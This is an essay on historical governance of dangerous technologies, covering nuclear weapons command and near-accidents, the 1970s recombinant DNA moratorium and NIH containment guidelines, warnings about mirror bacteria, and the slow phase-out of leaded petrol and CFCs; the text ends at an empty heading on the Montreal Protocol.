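President Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Gard 2012, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Later in the news conference he mentioned a possible 25. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The treaty explains only part of the gap between 25 and nine. Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, and many of the countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to. West Germany and Japan had American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes, and Sweden was already giving up its own while diplomats were drafting the treaty. The treaty added a way for a country to check that its neighbours were holding back too. Without inspections, each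 would have had to guess, and a wrong guess could have set off a regional arms race.

### Who can give the order

The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered the army to drop no more atomic bombs without his express approval. American presidents have kept that authority ever since. Neither Congress nor the secretary of defence has to agree to a launch. Officers use codes to confirm that an order comes from the president, but they have no procedure for checking whether it is wise. In the 1950s Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington, so more people could have started a nuclear war than the public believed.

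For years, nuclear weapons had few built-in safeguards against unauthorised use. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on aircraft with German pilots, guarded by a lone American sentry with a rifle. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. These locks interrupt the arming circuit until someone enters the right code, and later models disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

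Some officers disliked the locks because a lost code could make a weapon useless in a war. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma. Commanders want weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, but a measure that helps with one aim often harms the other. The US Navy's missile submarines had no comparable locks until the 1990s, because admirals feared that an attack might keep the codes from reaching the submarines.

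The Soviet Union faced the same problem and built a partly automatic system called Perimeter in the 1980s. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with Moscow failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch the missiles. The designers had considered making the system fully automatic but kept the officers.

Governments have since begun to promise publicly that people will make the decision. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024). The statement is short and political,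 covers only the final decision, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems, and that observers assume it mostly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring. If AI comes to analyse warnings of an attack, a president could make the decision personally and still depend on that analysis to know what was happening.

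### Goldsboro, 1961

Just after midnight on 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs leaked fuel and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died. Each bomb was about 250 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

As the aircraft broke up, it pulled out rods that were supposed to come out only when the crew dropped the bombs. In one bomb, this started the arming sequence. A timer ran, batteries came on and the parachute opened. When the bomb hit the ground, its impact sensor sent a firing signal. A single switch, which the crew had left in the safe position, prevented an explosion. The other bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb sank deep into a muddy field. Technicians found its switch pointing to "arm", though engineers later concluded that the impact had turned the indicator without closing the circuit.

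Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969. He counted four safety devices on the first bomb and judged that three had given no protection. He thought a short circuit as the aircraft broke up could plausibly have bypassed the fourth. The three devices failed together because they all responded to the bomb leaving the aircraft, so they were no more independent than the engines of the 747 that flew into volcanic ash. The fourth device, which depended instead on a deliberate action by the crew, worked.

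### The Soviet false alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received a satellite report that the United States had launched a missile. The system then reported four more. Tension was unusually high because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles and he distrusted the satellites, which were new. Ground radar could have confirmed an attack, but only after the missiles had risen above the horizon, and it never detected any. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as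 rocket flames.

Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch missiles. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and they might have waited for radar confirmation. Even so, the early-warning system had assigned its highest confidence level to a false report, and a person corrected it using knowledge that was not built into the system.

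### Good control or good luck

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear forces to test two theories about dangerous organisations. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and that leave operators little time to respond. More optimistic researchers had studied organisations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited backup systems, a strong safety culture, learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first. Sagan counted Morone and Woodhouse among the optimists.

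The optimists' view should have held for the nuclear forces, which had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Sagan searched military records and found many more close calls than officials had admitted. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighter jets to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

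Sagan also found that backup systems could create new dangers. The air force kept a B-52 flying near Thule, in Greenland, to watch the radar station there, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack or a technical fault. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed onto the ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the station, commanders in the United States could have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, which they had agreed to treat as evidence of an attack.

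Sagan was most pessimistic about learning from accidents. Officers who reported mistakes risked their careers, and secrecy kept one unit from hearing about another's accidents. Jones's review of Goldsboro remained secret until 2013. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots avoids both problems.

Todd La Porte, one of the optimists, replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that he and his colleagues had described how some organisations keep accidents rare and had never promised perfect safety. Bruno Tertrais, a French security analyst, went further in *On the Brink—Really?* (2017), arguing that most of the famous close calls were not very close, since several people or safeguards would still have had to fail before anyone used a weapon. This is a fair criticism of many popular accounts, including some accounts of Petrov's story. It is less convincing about Goldsboro, where one switch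 was the only safeguard left.

The military did learn from its accidents, though slowly. It stopped flying bombers with nuclear weapons on routine alert in 1968, after the Thule crash and a similar one in Spain two years earlier. Weapon designers later added parts that fail safely in a fire and switches that respond only to a complicated signal. An accidental explosion like the one that nearly happened at Goldsboro is probably much less likely today.

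The absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence of good controls than it seems. If the chance of a war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, the chance of avoiding one through the end of 2026 would have been about 46%. At 0.1% a year it would have been 93%, and at 3% about 10%. The record therefore counts against the most alarming estimates, but it doesn't establish whether the controls are good or merely adequate with some luck. The difference matters because at 1% a year, a nuclear war becomes more likely than not within 70 years.

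### Arms control in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear powers had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in stockpiles for potential use. Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the usable warheads. They also own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, which a false alarm could most easily lead someone to fire. The total is still falling, but only because the two countries are dismantling retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of usable stockpiles rose by about 130 warheads, largely because they revised their figure for Russia. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

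New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases, though inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Analysts no longer get the figures that the two governments used to publish under the treaty. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits while the two sides negotiated. President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his administration called for a new agreement that includes China.

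Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not agree on any limits. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, notes that the five oldest nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are also divided. Their review conference in May ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The members without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them partly in exchange for a promise of disarmament, which they have less reason to believe each year.

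### Inspections after the war with Iran

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its enrichment and accept unusually close inspection. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. They attacked nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

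The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, which made it harder for Iran to produce new material. But Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since June 2025, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency can no longer establish how much of it remains or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

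Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The agency is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, responds that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring amounts to blaming the victim of the attacks, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but it fears that a list of its nuclear sites could be used as a list of targets. The same fear helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

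## Recombinant DNA from moratorium to graded permission

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, although no such experiment had harmed anyone. The pause lasted until February 1975, when an international conference agreed that most of the work could go ahead under strict precautions. By 1982 American regulators had removed most of those precautions, as tests and experience suggested that the danger was small. Morone and Woodhouse thought recombinant DNA was the clearest example of their procedure because regulators started with tight rules and loosened them, whereas regulators in aviation and nuclear power often tightened the rules after an accident.

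### What the scientists feared

Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, explains how scientists usually splice DNA from one organism into another. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their main chromosome. A scientist takes out a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some of the loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The scientist then puts the loops into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. The added DNA is less than a thousandth of the bacterium's total, but if it contains a working gene, the bacterium may start making a new protein.

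In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He cancelled the experiment after some of his colleagues worried that a laboratory worker might swallow the bacteria and start an epidemic of an unknown disease.

Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made the technique much easier, and other laboratories were writing to ask for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and Berg chaired its committee.

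The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974. The committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to set up an advisory committee. The signatories admitted that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

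Boyer and Cohen, who developed the technique, both signed, so they were asking others to join them in holding back. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first voluntary one in the history of science and says everyone observed it. People who want a pause in AI development often cite this moratorium.

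### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with lawyers and reporters present. The organisers' summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that scientists design containment into every experiment and match it to the estimated risk. The organisers expected the first estimates to be largely guesswork, so they wanted precautions to start strict and change as knowledge improved. They also wanted scientists to keep deferring a few experiments, such as those using toxin genes or DNA from very dangerous germs.

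The NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the conference. It debated three versions of the rules, and the NIH director consulted outside experts and the public before he issued the guidelines in June 1976. The NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They applied to every laboratory doing this work with NIH money and banned six types of experiment, including the deliberate release of any recombinant organism into the environment.

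### How the containment levels worked

Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, set out the rules in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). Each permitted experiment needed a level of physical containment, to keep the bacteria inside the laboratory, and a level of biological containment, to make sure any that escaped would die.

| Level | Requirement |
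|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for procedures that could spray droplets |
| P3 | Air pressure kept low, so that air flows into the laboratory and not out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, inside an isolated laboratory |
| EK1 | K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with approved plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 | A weakened system in which the foreign DNA has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory |
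| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals or people |

An ordinary accident might involve a few thousand bacteria. If a worker swallowed 5,000 bacteria from an EK2 system, the chance that even one would survive with its foreign DNA would be at most about 1 in 20,000. Ten litres of dense culture can hold about ten trillion bacteria, and at the same rate 100,000 of them might survive. This helps explain why the guidelines banned batches over ten litres if the bacteria made a harmful product.

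The 1976 guidelines allowed a scientist to cut up all of a rat's DNA and copy the pieces in bacteria, but only under P3 physical containment and EK2 biological containment. These levels depended partly on where the DNA came from. Warm-blooded animals were more likely than frogs or insects to carry hidden viruses that could infect people, and because the pieces were random, the scientist could not know what was in them. Monkey DNA needed stronger containment because monkeys are more closely related to humans. The requirements could fall once the scientist had isolated a single gene and shown it to be harmless.

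No EK2 system existed when the guidelines came out, so the scientist would have had to wait. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the advisory committee, was developing a strain that needed nutrients it could not get in nature and that died in sunlight or bile. The NIH had certified it by January 1977. That winter, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public did not hear of the first experiment until *Science* reported it in September.

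### The evidence for loosening the rules

To start an epidemic, a recombinant bacterium would have to survive outside the laboratory, spread, and be dangerous. Morone and Woodhouse describe how researchers investigated each condition.

In at least four studies, researchers fed volunteers up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, and the bacteria did not settle in the gut. Another study followed 64 people who worked with K-12 for two years and never found it in their stools. Morone and Woodhouse write that none of the bacteria fed to the volunteers came out alive, but Singer had written that K-12 does survive its passage through the gut. A surviving bacterium could pass its plasmids to others on the way, so the guidelines required plasmids that cannot transfer themselves.

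In June 1977, infectious disease experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review this evidence. They agreed that K-12 does not establish itself in the human gut and that adding foreign DNA would not turn it into a dangerous germ. The chairman noted that antibiotics, starvation or low stomach acid could help bacteria settle there, and asked for more tests. The NIH advised people taking antibiotics to stay away from the work, though Morone and Woodhouse doubt that anyone could enforce this.

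The record on spread was also reassuring. Geneticists had used K-12 for more than thirty years without a known illness. Of almost 4,000 laboratory-acquired infections, two involved any kind of *E. coli*, and neither patient infected anyone else.

The NIH paid for an experiment that tried to make a dangerous recombinant bacterium, to find out whether one was possible. Researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations made the mice ill, and it did this far less often than the virus itself. Critics replied that this combination was a new route of infection that could not have existed without the technique. In a related experiment, hamsters developed tumours only when the researchers inserted two copies of a virus together. Most scientists thought the results showed that viral DNA was safer inside K-12 than in the virus, as virologists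 meeting at Ascot, England, had concluded in 1978.

Research under the guidelines also produced useful evidence by accident. In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes contain extra stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot process. A random piece of animal DNA was therefore much less likely to make a working protein in a bacterium than people had feared in 1974.

In December 1978 the NIH reduced biological containment for K-12 experiments to the lowest level and exempted some low-risk work from its guidelines. It relied on the feeding studies and the expert meetings, because the results of the mouse experiment weren't published until March 1979. Deciding before then was not ideal, since the mouse experiment was the most direct test of whether the bacteria could be dangerous. In 1981 the NIH exempted most work with K-12, which would have included the rat experiment, and by spring 1982 it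 no longer banned any category of experiment. It considered abolishing the guidelines that year but kept them.

After 1978 anyone could propose a change to the guidelines. The NIH published each proposal for comment, the advisory committee discussed it in public, and the guidelines changed about every three months, according to Talbot. They are still in force, but the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would also cover naturally occurring germs that cause disease and would reduce paperwork for low-risk research. The comment period ended in October 2026.

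### Conditions that helped

In 1974 the technique was about two years old, few laboratories could use it, and many of them needed plasmids from the people calling for the pause. The NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants. The other federal agencies that funded this research adopted the same rules, so few American university scientists could avoid them.

Very little money was at stake at first. The Asilomar summary noted that nobody had yet found a practical use for the technique. Genentech, the first company built on it, opened in 1976, and from then on scientists had more to lose from strict rules. Congress never extended the guidelines to private companies, so their compliance was voluntary. A pause would have been much harder to arrange if drug companies had already been selling insulin made by bacteria, as they were by the end of 1982.

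The weakened bacteria were probably the most important advantage, because they made mistakes reversible: any that escaped would die without anyone having to find them. They also made it safer to keep experimenting while the risk was uncertain. Nuclear regulators lost a similar advantage when reactors became too powerful for their containment buildings to be relied on in a meltdown, and they had no equivalent to the mouse experiments for testing that risk.

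Weakening does not work for an organism that has to live outdoors. In the early 1980s scientists wanted to spray crops with bacteria they had altered to protect plants from frost. A federal judge, John Sirica, delayed the first test in May 1984, and the bacteria did not reach a field until 1987. Researchers had to judge how the bacteria would behave in the open, and they could not learn that from their ten years of experience with K-12.

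### Criticisms of self-regulation

The most serious criticism was that scientists had regulated themselves. Scientists organised Asilomar and were the only members of the first NIH committee, and the NIH funded the research it regulated. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission that could license laboratories and fine offenders. By then leading scientists were telling Congress that the early fears had been exaggerated. Critics suspected them of uniting to avoid outside control. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill, and none of the 16 reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

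Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest played some part but doubt that it explains the agreement. They point out that scientists can build careers by proving their colleagues wrong, and that the Atomic Energy Commission funded the technology it regulated without ending disputes about reactor safety. The commission tried to hide some of the evidence that fuelled those disputes, however, which weakens the second point. A better explanation for the agreement is that sceptics could repeat the experiments on K-12, and nobody found a result that revived the alarm.

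Outsiders did get some say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted research at the two highest containment levels at Harvard and MIT, and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. From 1978 at least six of the 25 members of the NIH committee had to come from fields such as law, ethics and public health. Most of these changes came after scientists had designed the system, but the Cambridge board could still have recommended a ban.

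A second complaint was that the Asilomar organisers confined the meeting to accidental biological hazards and left out weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Their defenders say that 150 people could not have agreed on those subjects in four days, and that other bodies were better placed to deal with them. This defence is reasonable for ethics, since the NIH committee later reviewed proposals for human gene therapy in public, but it is less convincing for weapons. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after Asilomar, but the Soviet Union, which had joined it, secretly used genetic engineering to develop them, and rules against accidents could not prevent this.

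The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to the whole approach in *Science* in 1976, arguing that people can stop splitting atoms but cannot recall a new form of life. Singer and Berg disputed his arguments in the same journal (Fogelman 1987). Chargaff was right about organisms that can survive in the wild, but his objection is much weaker for a strain that dies outside the laboratory.

The risk also turned out to be small, so the method never faced a hard test. Talbot wrote in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant strains without demonstrating any hazard. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. Supporters answer that nobody could have known this in 1974 and that the precautions delayed some experiments by only a few years. That is a good defence of the decision, but the case shows only that scientists will accept a short pause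 and then welcome looser rules. If the mouse experiment had gone badly, they would have had to give up valuable research for good, and nobody knows whether they would have done so.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things use only one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and their DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed, but nobody has made one. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

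In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to notice one built from mirror-image molecules. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that mirror bacteria might therefore spread even where they found little food they could use. Some of the 38 had once worked towards making mirror life. Members of the group wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that this research should stop unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is acceptable.

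The immunologist Perrin complained that the warning had paid too little attention to how immune systems might adapt and to the many drugs that might work, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Ruslan Medzhitov of Yale, one of the 38, replied that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed because an escape could devastate the whole world. Perrin may be right about medicine, but drugs would not protect wild animals and plants.

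Several bodies have since supported the warning. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the analysis in 2025 and backed its main findings (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Scientists discussed the problem at Asilomar that year, fifty years after the original conference, and again in Paris. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund such work (ECOticias). In 2026 an American security organisation and a Chinese arms control association jointly declared that mirror life should never be created (GCBR Organization Updates, 2026).

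The strongest government action so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. It bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed rules. Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy works mainly through federal funding, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will obstruct research on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, and some scientists thought a ban premature, according to a *Science* report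 published in Chinese by Huxiu as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

In the 1970s, regulators allowed experiments under containment and used the results to decide what to allow next. That approach would be hard to repeat with mirror bacteria. Researchers can safely study how immune cells react to single mirror molecules, but they cannot find out how a mirror bacterium behaves without making one. They could weaken it, as Curtiss weakened K-12, but another laboratory could use the same methods to build a hardier version. If that version escaped and spread through soil and oceans, probably nobody could remove it.

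People are considering the danger early, which helps. No group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years, according to BBC Science Focus. No company depends on mirror bacteria, so giving them up sacrifices little. Scientists find it much harder to agree on the earlier steps, such as building the mirror version of a cell's protein-making machinery. That machinery would help chemists make drugs, but building it would also bring a living mirror cell closer.

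## Leaded petrol and CFCs, which spread slowly and escaped control

In May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, stopped selling leaded petrol so that a government committee could study its dangers, much as American biologists stopped their experiments in 1974 while experts judged the risks. Sales resumed the next year, and Americans went on burning leaded petrol for seven decades. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, spread over a similar period and damaged the ozone layer. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, led the invention of both products. They spread slowly enough for people to react, but did great harm before governments stopped them.

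### The committee of 1925

In the early 1920s car engines often "knocked" because some of the fuel ignited at the wrong moment. In 1921 Midgley found that a few millilitres of tetraethyl lead in each gallon prevented this. A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, sold the first leaded petrol in February 1923.

In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died and about 35 others fell ill. Workers at two other plants had died too, and several cities and states briefly banned the fuel. The deaths proved that the concentrated additive was deadly, but did not show whether traces of lead in exhaust would hurt the public.

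*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech by Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, who predicted that conditions would worsen "so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. This is a problem for supporters of slow technology, because gradual spread can hide a harm. If the air gets slightly worse each year, no single year stands out, and eventually researchers have no unexposed people left for comparison.

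The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference on 20 May 1925 and then appointed a committee of experts, which had about seven months to report. It examined 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio, found no one clearly made ill by leaded petrol, and concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer and wider use might cause diseases that develop more slowly, and it asked the government to keep studying the question, but the government did not.

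The company's rollout looks much like gradual deployment, since it started small, paused for a test and resumed with permission. But the test lasted months, and the harm took years to appear. The committee asked for further study because it knew its own was too short, but nobody made continued sales depend on the results.

### Who paid for the research

For the next forty years, people paid by the industry did most of the research on leaded petrol. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont, which manufactured the additive. He held that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He also expected critics to prove that ordinary people were ill before anyone restricted the fuel, and hardly anyone outside his laboratory had the money to investigate.

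Kehoe's measurements did help factories protect their workers. His worst mistake was his choice of comparison group. To find the natural level of lead in people, he tested farmers in rural Mexico, far from traffic. He found lead in them too, but they ate from lead-glazed pottery, so their levels were not natural.

In 1959 the Public Health Service let companies put more lead in each gallon of petrol. Its advisers regretted that nobody had done the research requested in the 1926 report.

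Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to challenge Kehoe through his work on the age of the Earth, which he calculated by measuring traces of lead in meteorites. Lead from the air and from dust kept contaminating his samples, so he built an extremely clean laboratory and began to investigate where the lead came from. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people naturally would, which meant that the levels Kehoe called typical were not natural.

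Patterson then looked for a dated record in Greenland ice. He and his colleagues found that snow from 1965 contained more than 200 times as much lead as ice from about 800 BC, and that the steepest rise came after 1940. By then Patterson had lost research money from the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

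Patterson had shown that the pollution was new and widespread, but not that everyday amounts made people ill. In the 1970s American health officials worried about children only at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood or more, roughly the level at which they develop stomach pain and clumsiness, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. In 1979, 56 years after leaded petrol went on sale, Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the teeth of children without symptoms and found that those with more lead did worse on intelligence tests. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of harm to IQ at relatively low levels to that year.

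### How the United States gave up lead

American regulators had acted a few years earlier, partly to protect catalytic converters rather than children. Carmakers needed the converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, and lead ruins the catalyst. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore made larger filling stations offer unleaded petrol from July 1974. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded fuel for its cars.

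The EPA also limited lead on health grounds in December 1973. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall drafting that rule and stress how much it owed to independent scientists and to research supported by public bodies such as the National Institutes of Health. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule, holding that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm.

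A national health survey soon supplied better evidence. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the decline in the lead refiners used in petrol. Blood levels should not have fallen this way if most of the lead had been natural, as Kehoe believed. In 1985 the EPA cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by 91%, and on 1 January 1996 it became illegal to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles.

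Other countries took longer. A United Nations partnership that started in 2002 aimed to end the use of leaded petrol worldwide by the end of 2008, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Innospec, one of the last manufacturers of the additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Many small propeller aircraft still use leaded fuel.

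### An estimate of the harm

McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, a figure that *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* repeats. They used blood tests from national surveys going back to 1976, and for earlier years they inferred children's lead levels from the amount of leaded petrol Americans had used. They then applied the relationship that earlier studies had found between a child's blood lead and later IQ, and added up the losses.

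The total is about 2.6 points per person, though the older blood levels are inferred. Petrol probably did not cause the whole loss, because some of the lead came from paint, pipes and food cans. But the exposure is well documented. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8% of young American children tested in 1976–1980 had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre, over 300 times the estimated pre-industrial level.

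Parents and doctors could not notice a loss of 2.6 IQ points in a particular child, and even researchers could find it only by comparing many children. But a loss of that size matters a great deal across a population. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone lost 2.6 points, that share would rise to about 3.4%, an increase of about half.

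### CFCs and a prediction from theory

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. CFCs are neither flammable nor poisonous in ordinary use. Midgley demonstrated this to an audience of chemists in 1930 by inhaling a CFC and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. CFCs passed the tests that people thought to run, and for four decades they seemed to be among the safest industrial chemicals.

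In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs after they escape. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also means that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They slowly rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, which it gives up in a later reaction. It can repeat this tens of thousands of times before it reacts with something else. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, and Morone and Woodhouse recall warnings of millions of extra cases.

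Before anyone had measured any ozone loss from CFCs, many consumers stopped buying sprays that contained them, and the United States banned most of these sprays in 1978. Sprays accounted for about half of American CFC use, but manufacturers could easily replace the CFCs with a hydrocarbon or a pump.

Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level. Meanwhile, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, had scaled back its search for substitutes.

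### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

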